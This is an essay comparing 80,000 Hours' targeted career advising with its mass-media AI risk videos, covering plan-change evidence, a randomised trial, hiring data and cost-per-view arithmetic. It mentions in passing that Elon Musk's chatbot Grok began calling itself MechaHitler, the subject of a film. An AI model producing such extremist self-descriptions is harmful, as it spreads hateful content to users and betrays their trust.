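# Should 80,000 Hours and similar groups favour mass-media AI risk outreach over targeted career advising?

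## What 80,000 Hours changed in 2025, and what it still does

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that offers free research, advice and job leads to people who want to do good through their work. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a career. The organisation grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Since March 2025 it has focused its new work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do.

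80,000 Hours produces a website, a career guide in book form, a podcast of long interviews, and documentary-style videos about AI risk for the public. The videos appear on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its career services team holds free one-on-one advising calls with applicants it selects, sends hiring managers lists of candidates, and runs a job board of openings it thinks worth taking. In 2024, the website drew 6.6 million visits, and advisers received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, according to the organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). The whole organisation cost about $10.4 million to run that year.

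A group like 80,000 Hours has to decide whether its next dollar or staff hour should go to content that might reach millions or to more conversations with a small number of carefully chosen people. Someone who believes that advising has done more good so far could still prefer to fund a video next, if advisers already see nearly everyone worth seeing. A donor who could pay for only one of the two jobs that Koehler (2026) advertised in May 2026 would have to judge which does more good. One was for an adviser, who would take 10 to 12 calls a week on a salary of $121,000 to $205,000. The other was for an operational partner to Aric Floyd, the host of AI in Context, at $125,000 to $145,000.

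Advising and video are measured in different units. Advisers look for plan changes, which are changes in someone's intended career that the person attributes to the service. Video makers can count watch hours, the total time all viewers spend watching. 80,000 Hours also counts engagement hours, its measure of time spent with its content, but it excludes advising calls and the job board, so donors can't use a jump in engagement hours to judge advising. For either service, a donor wants to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference the service made compared with what would have happened without it.

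### The March 2025 announcement

Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announced the new direction on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). A near-identical text appeared on the organisation's own site as *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Bowerman gave three reasons: AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier; laws and norms for AI were not yet settled, so there was still time to influence them; and 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people do so.

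The forum user David Mathers objected to the first reason within hours. Bowerman had cited a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site. Mathers pointed out that an AI system could meet that question's criteria by passing some benchmarks and assembling a complicated model car, without being able to replace a human knowledge worker. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

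80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and podcast episodes on other subjects online, but said it might promote the articles less and expected to publish no new ones unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Staff would judge a topic by how much work on it helps AI go better, which left room for subjects such as biosecurity, where AI adds to the danger. On 4 April Bowerman set out what this meant for each programme. About 80% of podcast episodes would deal with AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The job board would set a higher standard for roles outside AI. The website would keep sending new visitors to the general career guide. Advising would change little, since advisers had for some years favoured applicants interested in the organisation's top problems, especially AI. In September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still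 listed profiles of factory farming, global health and climate change.

Bowerman called the plan a bet. He promised to identify signs that it was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely course or the organisation's ability to make a difference. But he set a fairly high threshold for changing direction.

80,000 Hours has since changed one of the estimates behind its strategy. Until January 2026, the announcement on its site referred to AGI "by 2030"; the wording is now "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it puts more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on arrival by 2030, and less than half on either. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, an episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) recalled making a video about why experts expected AGI later than before, but opinion reversed as he was finishing it. AI agents had begun to complete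 software tasks that take a professional a full day. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy through both changes in outlook.

### Video added, advising kept

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours did not present video as competing with advising. It had decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, well before the change of direction, because its marketing team's videos had done well and audiences were moving from text to video. Chana Messinger began as head of video in February 2025, and AI in Context launched on 9 July. Its first long film has since passed ten million views. 80,000 Hours hopes the videos will cause career changes, but also raise the status of relevant ideas and move people to act.

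80,000 Hours continued advising but raised the bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about a fifth. Advisers also began offering calls to talented people who had not applied but could contribute to AI safety soon. The organisation cut back its advertising. It had spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that these were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It planned to reduce marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and to put more into its own content, starting with video. The analysis is evidence against pursuing reach for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence about AI in Context, because a half-hour film may affect people quite differently from an advert.

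80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 lists 50 staff. Twenty worked on content and promotion for a wide public: 7 on the podcast, 6 on the website, 4 on video and 3 in marketing. Another 12 were in career services, which includes the job board and headhunting as well as advising, and the remaining 18 were in operations and the chief executive's office. The organisation is therefore less committed to selection than a comparison of career services with video alone would suggest. The video team had just doubled, and now had as many people as there were advisers. The four advisers planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026.

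80,000 Hours now publishes these updates every six months, but in September 2026 the latest one listed in its *Organisational reviews* was still the one for late 2025. Smaller signs from later in 2026 point to both targeted career work and mass outreach. In August, De Santis (2026), in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, advertised for more headhunters as well as podcast staff, after a quarter in which the headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. On 25 November, Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk*, addressed readers who cannot switch careers, and described a use for a mass audience that doesn't require anyone to change jobs. He argued that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue is not yet important enough to them, compared with other issues, for governments to fear them.

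### A few exceptional careers, and viewers who cost nothing

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours still describes a narrow target audience of English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and unusually open to thinking impartially about large-scale problems. This focus is based on the premise that career impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of it.

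An invented example shows why this favours selection. Suppose 1,000 people are interested in working on AI risk, and ten of them will do half of all the good the 1,000 do. Each of the ten then does about 99 times as much as the average person among the other 990. An adviser with time for 50 calls who picks names at random will on average speak to people responsible for 5% of the total. If screening puts five of the ten among those 50, the figure rises to about 27%, more than five times as much for the same hours of advising.

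The heavy tail produces this result only if somebody can recognise the ten beforehand and a conversation changes what they do. 80,000 Hours assumes that people who go on to have a lot of impact tend to show potential when young, and that it can attract and engage them. If the ten were impossible to spot, the heavy tail would instead be a reason to reach all 1,000 and hope the ten were listening.

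The other premise is that an extra user of the website, job board, podcast or videos costs almost nothing, whereas every additional advising call takes up an adviser's time. A film costs much the same to make whether ten thousand people watch it or ten million, so the cost per viewer falls as the audience grows, and even a tiny average effect on each viewer could add up to a good return. This favours reach, but less strongly than it first appears, because additional money would pay for part of a new film, at full production cost and with an unknown audience, rather than for more viewers of an existing one. 80,000 Hours itself draws a more modest conclusion from the low cost of extra users, which is that it need not mind attracting people outside its target audience.

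Both premises can be true, and 80,000 Hours' plan combines them by using content to bring people in and career services to help them into jobs. Under that plan, a video is partly a way to find applicants, so its value depends on what limits advising. Advisers received about seven applications for every call they held in 2024, and 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that staffing was the main limit on advising's growth. More applications of the same quality would mostly lengthen the queue. To add much value, a video would have to attract better candidates than those already applying, send viewers straight to jobs and courses, or do some good unrelated to careers.

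### Objections on the EA Forum

The complaints that followed the announcement were about dropping other causes, which is a separate decision from choosing between video and advising. They are still relevant to that choice because a group that talks mainly about one problem will attract different people to everything it offers.

Most of the worry was about how people would find their way into EA. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in EA, more than named anything else, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. In the thread under Bowerman's post, a user called Rockwell argued that newer projects could not soon replace the refinement, search ranking and trust that 80,000 Hours had built up over thirteen years. Another user, zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, cited survey evidence that about 30% of people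 in EA would not have joined if EA had not focused on their top cause. Noah Birnbaum, a student organiser at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice.

Bowerman answered that the organisation's purpose is to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Messinger agreed that the loss was real but thought it was worth accepting. Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped to gain older people who would respond to the urgency. She also argued that because impact varies so much between careers, the shift could still do more good overall. This is the heavy-tail premise again, used here to justify risking a smaller audience. The survey can't settle the disagreement because its respondents found 80,000 Hours before the change, so their answers indicate how much was at stake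 but not how much has since been lost.

Others objected to how 80,000 Hours made the decision. BiologyTranslated (2025), in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, complained that it had not consulted the public or given advance warning, which might have allowed other advice services to prepare. Only other forum users replied to that post. One said the pivot formalised what had long been true and preferred that 80,000 Hours say so bluntly; another doubted that notice would have achieved much. In the main thread, Messinger said that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the shift for more than a year, and Cody Fenwick, also on the staff, said that it published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and coordinate. These two replies address whether the decision was rushed and whether it was kept secret once made, but neither shows that 80,000 Hours consulted anyone outside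 the organisation.

Rockwell and Håkon Harnes wanted the AI work to have its own brand, leaving the 80,000 Hours name to a broad career service. Koehler replied that staff were considering a second website but leaned weakly against it, and had no plans for a new organisation. Koehler argued that building one would take time staff did not think they had, and that an organisation that compares causes impartially should tell its existing audience what it has concluded. A user named Jason asked whether general or AI career advice would be easier for someone else to provide if 80,000 Hours could provide only one for the next few years. The video team did get its own name, AI in Context, while the career service kept the old one.

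The last request, from untanglerfish, was that 80,000 Hours commit publicly to resuming its broader work if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Another user asked when the promised warning signs would appear and how likely the staff thought they were to be wrong. Staff replied to neither in the thread, although Koehler had told Harnes that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact and better for the world. When 80,000 Hours revised its date in 2026, it gave no such threshold in the footnote explaining the change.

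The expected arrival date of AGI affects which programmes to run as well as which causes to prioritise. A student who follows an adviser's suggestion may need years of training before contributing anything, so an advising call is worth more if AGI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2028. 80,000 Hours restarted headhunting in 2023, after a pause of more than two years, partly because the prospect of transformative AI arriving soon had made quick results more attractive.

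## Targeted advising: what it achieves, and whether AI safety lacks people

Applying for an advising call takes about ten minutes. The form has two substantive questions, which ask what problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and what careers they are considering. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, advisers look for people who make social impact a main career goal, think about it analytically, know the basics of the organisation's advice, want to work on its priority problems (especially AI risk) and could excel in a demanding job. Software reviews applications first, using criteria that staff developed from more than 20,000 applications they had read by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When 80,000 Hours is highly confident that staff would agree with the software's result, it may act on that result without anyone reading the application.

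Successful applicants give more information, choose an adviser and book a video call. The adviser tries to work out what the person is unusually well placed to do, and whether they have a realistic picture of the problem they want to work on. According to 80,000 Hours' May 2026 job advert, *Open position*, advisers decide during the call which introduction or objection is most likely to change what someone does next. They also suggest openings, introduce people to experts and hiring managers, and have made some small grants. They stay in touch with some advisees afterwards.

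Advisers often help people most by telling them about a job they had missed. Encouragement and well-chosen reading have also contributed to some of the largest career changes. But people quite often say that filling in the preparation form was useful, which they could do without an adviser.

80,000 Hours reported that its advisers received 909 applications and held 284 calls in 2020, or about three applications per call. By 2024 there were about seven applications per call. Turning people down can do harm. In the forum thread *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of advising recalled an unsuccessful application to the service and said that other rejections had made job searches lose all momentum.

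The advisers' target for early 2026 implies about 1,200 calls a year. The May advert was for up to three more advisers, who could roughly double that number. But recruiting them is slow, so a donor who wants more calls may have to wait. In the last quarter of 2025, the team ran three multi-day assessments of candidates and signed on one new adviser. Koehler wrote in May that it had probably been a mistake for 80,000 Hours not to grow earlier.

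### Ratings, plan changes and what would have happened anyway

Advisees rated their calls an average of 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024, compared with 5.91 in 2020, when advisers were far less selective. 80,000 Hours also has an AI career adviser, a chatbot that anyone can use without applying. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, 2026) reports an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses to a question that appears after the chatbot's fourth message. A service can therefore score six out of seven before it has had time to change anyone's career. The similar scores don't show that the chatbot is as good as a human adviser, because different people were answering a different question.

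80,000 Hours also says that 76% of its advisees changed their plans to something with more impact. Plan changes are closer to what a donor cares about, but some of these advisees would have made the same change without a call. People tend to seek career advice when they are already considering a change, and advisers pick applicants they expect to do well. Comparing advisees with rejected applicants wouldn't solve the problem, because the two groups differ in the qualities that advisers select for.

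80,000 Hours has tried several ways of estimating its counterfactual effect. In an older review, it scored plan changes at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, with negative scores possible, based on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much it altered the person's impact. In 2019 it replaced this system with two measures, one of which counts people who took a different job or degree course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without the organisation. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met that standard. Staff rated the counterfactual effects as most impressive in 19 responses and moderately impressive in another 69. These people could have used any of the organisation's services, and they most often named the website as the most important for their change. That is some evidence for broad reach, although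 far more people read the website than speak to an adviser.

For the other measure, staff study the most promising cases in depth and estimate how many extra years of work each adds to a priority field, adjusted for impact. They often interview the person and others who can assess the work. The process takes hundreds of hours and the results arrive years late. It also relies on judgement, and raters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier scores. People may give 80,000 Hours too much credit when its own staff ask the questions, so one year the organisation had a third party do the interviews. It can't publish the case studies, so outsiders can't check them. The May 2026 advert listed impact evaluation of the advising programme among the tasks a new adviser might take on.

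The value of an advising call depends on who would otherwise have done the advisee's job, as well as on whether the call led the advisee to take it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an advisee would not have taken a job without the call. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the call gets credit for 40% of what the advisee achieves there. If a runner-up would have done the job 80% as well, the credit falls to 8%, leaving aside what the advisee and the runner-up would each have done instead. The value of advising therefore depends heavily on how scarce good candidates are.

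### A randomised trial of a similar service

The best way to measure the effect of an advising call is to choose at random who gets one. Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work that benefits animals, did this with applicants from 2020. Its calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. It invited 68 of the 134 applicants at random and turned down the rest, and 62 people had a call. Six months after applying, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, the career steps they had taken, and how much impact they expected to have.

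The invited group scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on career-related behaviour. Most of that difference came from about one extra person in ten reporting each of several steps, such as getting a role they thought would help animals, or substantially changing how much they donated or volunteered. The invited group also scored 0.48 points higher on expected impact, roughly equivalent to a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale, such as from "no change" to "somewhat higher". The organisation found no effect on attitudes, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. It had predicted better results, but still thought these were impressive if the calls had caused them.

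The calls may not have caused these differences, because more people dropped out of the control group than out of the invited group, so those who answered the second survey may no longer have been comparable. The survey would overstate the benefit of the calls if the missing controls had mostly found good jobs on their own, and understate it if they had mostly lost interest. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the study, said in a comment that some statistical methods can put limits on this error, but that the limits tend to be very wide. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data using different methods and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant.

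Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This avoided the uneven dropout and the temptation for participants to please their advisers. The organisation called the results promising, but the job ratings were subjective and most people take longer to act on a new plan. Reinstein suggested checking again later, with a rater who didn't know which group each participant had been in.

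The trial was also too small to test 80,000 Hours' belief that a few exceptional careers account for most of the benefit. If one call in fifty led to such a career, 68 invitations would produce one or two, and after six months it would be hard to tell which careers those were.

In a parallel trial, Animal Advocacy Careers tested a nine-week online course. It invited 161 of 321 applicants, and 42 of those invited completed the whole course. The invited group scored 0.67 points higher than its control group on career plans. Calls had taken about 3.5 times as much staff time per person invited. Each additional call would take about two hours of staff time, whereas another place on the course would take almost none. The organisation guessed that a call did slightly more for each participant, but that the course was slightly more cost-effective. Using a rough model, it estimated that a scaled-up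 course would be about twice as cost-effective as scaled-up calls, but the uncertainty was so wide that it put little weight on the figure.

Reinstein thought the evidence too weak for such comparisons, since different people had applied for each service, and those who wanted calls already knew more about EA. Yet the staff's impression was that calls most helped people who were keen to help animals and already taking steps to do so, but didn't yet know much about EA. They also saw promise in professionals with skills that animal charities found hard to recruit. 80,000 Hours prefers applicants who already know its basic ideas. If the impression from animal advocacy also holds for AI safety, that preference may exclude some of the people a call would help most.

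### Experienced people, new entrants and jobs

One argument for moving more people into AI safety is that a lack of suitable people holds the field back more than a lack of money or jobs. Technical research, however, does not seem short of new entrants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring needs, describes strong routes into the field for young researchers but a shortage of senior ones to mentor them, for example as research managers. Money alone doesn't fix this shortage quickly, because a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers. The review found weaker routes into policy and governance, so new entrants may still be more valuable there.

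Employers have described a similar shortage. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A strong track record could mean years of professional experience or a few impressive projects, so some young applicants could have one. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people running leading organisations in the field. Several of them named the same few programmes when asked how job hunters should build their skills.

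Places on such programmes are scarce too. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains researchers under experienced mentors, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications for its fellowships grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who go on to work in the field grows only 1.25-fold. In an earlier comment, Kidd put the programme's acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find better options.

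Kidd also reported that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year. That is evidence against a shortage of mentors, unless many of the applicants are unsuitable or have nowhere to employ the people they train. Kidd's own explanation is that the field has too few founders and gives them too little status, which limits how many organisations can hire. He acknowledged that he is a founder himself and had less evidence than he would like.

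A commenter on Kidd's post replied that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already hire a great many people, but thought that helping many of those employers grow would have bad consequences. Whether AI safety is short of jobs therefore depends partly on whether work at the leading AI companies counts as a good outcome. Kidd said that the quality of MATS participants had risen with every cohort for four years, but the commenter took this as a sign that MATS was judging people badly.

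Advertised jobs are mostly for experienced people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The snapshot counts the leading AI companies separately and misses jobs that employers fill through personal contacts. It also over-represents jobs that are hard to fill, because those stay open longest, so it is better evidence that experienced people are scarce than that junior jobs rarely come up.

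A shortage of experienced people favours targeted advising, provided that advisers can find them. Someone who already manages a team may need only a reason to move and an introduction, and an advising call can provide both. A video that persuades thousands more students to apply to MATS would do much less to ease this shortage. But experienced engineers, managers and officials work in many fields, and some will never have heard of 80,000 Hours, so broad publicity may reach a few whom advisers would miss. Advisers may also find others through their own outreach, since the May advert described plans to seek out potential founders and reach more senior audiences.

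### What the job board and headhunters have found

80,000 Hours' job board is open to everyone, and users clicked on its vacancies 961,519 times in 2024. In its update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported about 181 new placements, which it learned of by surveying 91 employers. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, about 20.8% of top candidates came from the job board. Employers were as satisfied as in 2024, with a median score of 8 out of 10, even though the board was sending them more weak applicants. This is a point in favour of broad outreach, since it shows that an open service can supply good candidates even if it also gives employers more applications to reject.

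Some of those 181 people would have found the same job elsewhere, and some employers would have hired someone nearly as good. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) tried to account for this when evaluating its own job board. It interviewed people who had found jobs through the board and adjusted for how important the roles were and what would have happened otherwise. It valued eight known placements at 2.7 units, where one unit is roughly the impact of an additional top candidate taking an average job at an effective animal charity. Applying the same ratio to 80,000 Hours' 181 placements would give about 61 units, but the two boards may differ a great deal.

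Headhunters start from a vacancy and look for people to fill it. 80,000 Hours had paused its headhunting service partly because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising. From the service's return in 2023 to mid-2025, the team ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which it had some counterfactual effect, or about one for every twenty searches. 80,000 Hours said that 15 people had taken roles in 2025 that would probably have gone unfilled without a search, because the employers had not been considering these people and they had not applied by other routes. This is good evidence that the employers would not otherwise have hired these people, but they might have hired others.

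De Santis reported in August 2026 that headhunters had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. By then, automation had cut the staff time for some searches from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. Even so, in late 2025 the team shifted its development work towards searches with more human involvement, because it valued a few excellent lists for top organisations above many good ones.

In mid-2025 the headhunting team said its main constraint was a shortage of suitable vacancies. A year later De Santis said the biggest constraint was the breadth and quality of its candidate data. The database held more than 16,000 people, yet about half of those whom employers hired for the roles had never been in it. This favours wider reach. But employers found the missing people by other means, which suggests that many were already in contact with the field, so a film for the general public may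 not be the best way to fill the gap. 80,000 Hours planned to hire someone to improve the database, partly through partnerships with fellowships and similar organisations.

The AI adviser can also enlarge the database, since users can choose to share their details with the headhunters. A commenter on Addison's post suggested also using the information it gathers to decide who gets a call with a human. Advisers would then know much more about each candidate than they learn from a ten-minute application, and the people they turned down would already have had some advice.

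## Mass video: whom it reaches, what they take in and what that is worth

AI in Context's first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million watch hours by late December 2025, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025). Its makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The film retells AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The second film, about the day in summer 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 watch hours.

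Messinger's rough estimates of the cost, including staff time, were $160,000 for the first film and $174,000 for the second. Aric Floyd, the team's host, had earlier put the first film's total at $126,000, and nearly all of the difference comes from the value placed on staff hours. Messinger assumed the second film took the same 450 staff hours as the first, without asking the staff again.

A third film, released in March 2026, is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that the second film had passed 3 million views by then. In April, 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* listed these three long films.

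Messinger wrote in the retrospective that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether the films changed anyone's behaviour. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators asked what the team was evaluating for, and noted that there was no clear evidence that animal welfare documentaries were a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed that the team had no final measure of impact and hoped to have more clarity within a quarter or two. In May 2026, Koehler's advert for jobs on the video team still described the films by their view counts and the second film's Webby award.

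The team's methods favour a large audience over a selected one. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of versions of the preview image for each film, most of them after launch, and running tests of about six hours to see which does best. YouTube then shows the film to whoever seems likely to watch it. In September 2025 Messinger told forum users that the team was still finding out whether it could make good videos, and would think more about reaching the right people later.

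### Watch hours and reading hours

Messinger put the cost of the first film at $0.11 per watch hour and the second at $0.39, although the published totals for the second give about $0.42. Both are very cheap, but an hour of viewing may be worth much less to 80,000 Hours than an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to belong to its target audience and probably engage less deeply. On the other hand, more of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. Messinger thought a watch hour might reasonably be worth anything from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour.

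The first film cost $0.33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading at 1/3, and $33 at 1/300. For the second film, the $0.42 figure gives a range of about $1.25 to $125.

The choice of discount also determines how much the films added to the organisation's reach. Together they had about 1.8 million watch hours by December 2025, three times the engagement hours for all of 80,000 Hours' content in 2024. If a watch hour is worth a third of an ordinary engagement hour, the films slightly more than doubled the 2024 total. If it is worth 1/300, they added about 1% to it.

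In a comment on the review that 80,000 Hours posted on the forum, Vasco Grilo divided the organisation's 2024 costs by its engagement hours and got an average of $18.0 per hour. The first film does better than that average if a watch hour is worth more than about 1/160 of an engagement hour, and the second does if it is worth more than about 1/43.

But the $18 figure overstates what an hour of engagement costs the rest of 80,000 Hours. The costs cover the whole organisation, while the engagement hours leave out its career services and most of the time that came from paid marketing. The film budgets, by contrast, cover only production. Nearly two thirds of the 2024 hours came from the podcast, so the average doesn't show what an hour of reading costs either. A fairer test would compare a new film with a new article or podcast episode, with the same share of overheads added to each. Messinger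 wrote that even at 1/300, the films' cost was towards the lower end of the range for other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, which implies that it accepts more than $33 an hour for some of them.

### Films and advising calls

The first film cost roughly what an adviser earns in a year. An adviser holds about 300 calls a year at the rate planned for early 2026, or about 500 at the pace in the May advert. The film got 8.9 million views, so it did as much good as a year of calls if one view in about 18,000 to 30,000 was worth as much as a call. The second film's budget would have paid for about 325 to 545 calls, so to match them, one view in about 5,000 to 8,000 had to be worth as much as a call.

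| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views, December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.42 ($0.39 as published) |
| Cost per equivalent hour of reading | $0.33 to $33 | $1.25 to $125 |
| Views per call forgone | 18,000 to 30,000 | 5,000 to 8,000 |

The first film brought the channel about 197,000 new subscribers and the second about 50,000. If only new subscribers benefited, about one in 400 to 650 of those from the first film would need to gain as much as an advisee does from a call, and about one in 90 to 150 of those from the second.

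These calculations treat salary as the whole cost of advising. If overheads, screening and recruitment doubled the cost of a call, the same money would buy half as many calls, and the first film would match advising if only one view in about 36,000 to 59,000 did as much good as a call. The calculations also count each view as a different person, but some people watched more than once, and the average view of the first film lasted only about ten minutes. They also assume that an extra adviser would find applicants as promising as those who get calls now. The value of a call is uncertain too, so the calculations can rank the two services only for someone who has an estimate of how many viewers benefit as much as an advisee.

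The biggest assumption is that the next film will also be a hit. Had the first drawn 50,000 views, the top of the team's own forecast, one view in every 100 to 170 would have had to be worth as much as a call. The first two films each drew more than a million views, which makes an audience that small less likely for the next one, but the second got less than a third of the first one's audience. A donor deciding whether to fund another film should give more weight to the second, because Messinger thought the first owed a lot of its success to its subject, AI 2027. The BBC's video on the same subject had also done unusually well.

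Extra money may not produce films quickly. Messinger identified scriptwriting as the main bottleneck, and thought that an average of more than three months per film would be too slow if AGI might come soon. The third film came out five months after the second, which Messinger and Floyd attributed to avoiding the holidays and attempting something more ambitious. They planned to have three people working on scripts in parallel.

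### Scoring channels against each other

A donor could also fund someone else's videos. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put channels on a common scale, using this formula:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people who are more influential or at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity covers how important a message is and how well it gets across, and is 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer most wants viewers to hear. For example, a scorer who prefers career changes to calls for a pause in AI development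 could give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

The first AI in Context film had about 84 million viewer-minutes, or 525 per dollar using Messinger's cost figure. Ratings of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would give it a score of 1,050, while ratings of 2, 0.1 and 0.5 would give about 53. Both sets of ratings fall within the ranges that Abramovitch and Chen consider normal. They estimated that paying to promote an existing video buys about 8 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, so even the lower score compares well with advertising. But it is well below the 150 to 300 that they reported for good AI safety channels.

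The supposedly objective inputs can be just as unreliable. Abramovitch and Chen gave Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok clips a score of 18. Trazzi replied that they had underestimated viewing time by an order of magnitude and had counted $24,000 in costs when the grant had paid $8,000 for the work so far. Those two changes raised the score to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi's unpaid weeks of work also had value. Using that cost and the corrected viewing time, Trazzi later arrived at 160. These changes to cost and viewing time alone raised the original score 9- to 22-fold. The two sides also disagreed about quality, which Abramovitch and Chen had rated 0.1 overall, while Trazzi first proposed 2.0 and then settled on 1.0.

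Miles also objected that he had received far less than the $1 million Abramovitch and Chen had assumed, and that they had left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computing channel. He calculated that they had understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. Errors of this size make even the ranking of the channels unreliable. Abramovitch and Chen had presented their scores as a first attempt and didn't want them to cause large shifts in funding.

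A channel's budget also strongly affects its score. Abramovitch and Chen initially found that Rational Animations, which makes animated films, had received $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in EA, and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The channel then confirmed that its grants totalled $4,395,132. It had the most views of any channel they assessed, but it had spent more than all the others combined and came eighth in cost-effectiveness. To reach a large audience, 80,000 Hours has also paid to sponsor established channels such as Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos. A sponsor gets access to an existing audience, but only for a short message, and has to pay again for the next one.

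Another objection is that minutes are the wrong measure. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed using the share of views that lead to an action instead. Trazzi's example was a video in which the small channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A film that Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails.

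Donors learn more from counting actions than from counting minutes watched, but an email that takes seconds to send is hard to compare with a career change that takes years. Trazzi accepted that a video could be an early step towards such a change, and suggested judging each kind of video by its place in that process. Trazzi also suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether visits to its advising pages rose after Miles linked to them in a video on AI safety careers. That would show whether the video sent people to the service, but not how many of them later changed jobs.

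### What viewers take in

A large audience is less useful if people come away with the wrong idea. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the EA movement, described a "fidelity model" of spreading ideas. He worried that complicated ideas would become distorted as they passed from person to person. He proposed judging a method of communication by how many ideas it can convey, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting makes people willing to reconsider their views, and whether the communicator can adjust the message to suit feedback. A long conversation does well on all four, while a newspaper story usually does badly.

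The standard example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In its early years, 80,000 Hours recommended this as one option among several. Journalists found it the most striking part of the advice, and many people came to think it was the main recommendation.

The example applies only partly to AI in Context, because its staff write and edit the films themselves. They can spend half an hour on a subject, ask technical advisers to check the script, and publish corrections or further reading. But unlike an adviser on a call, they can't see when a viewer has misunderstood something, and they can't control how viewers retell the story.

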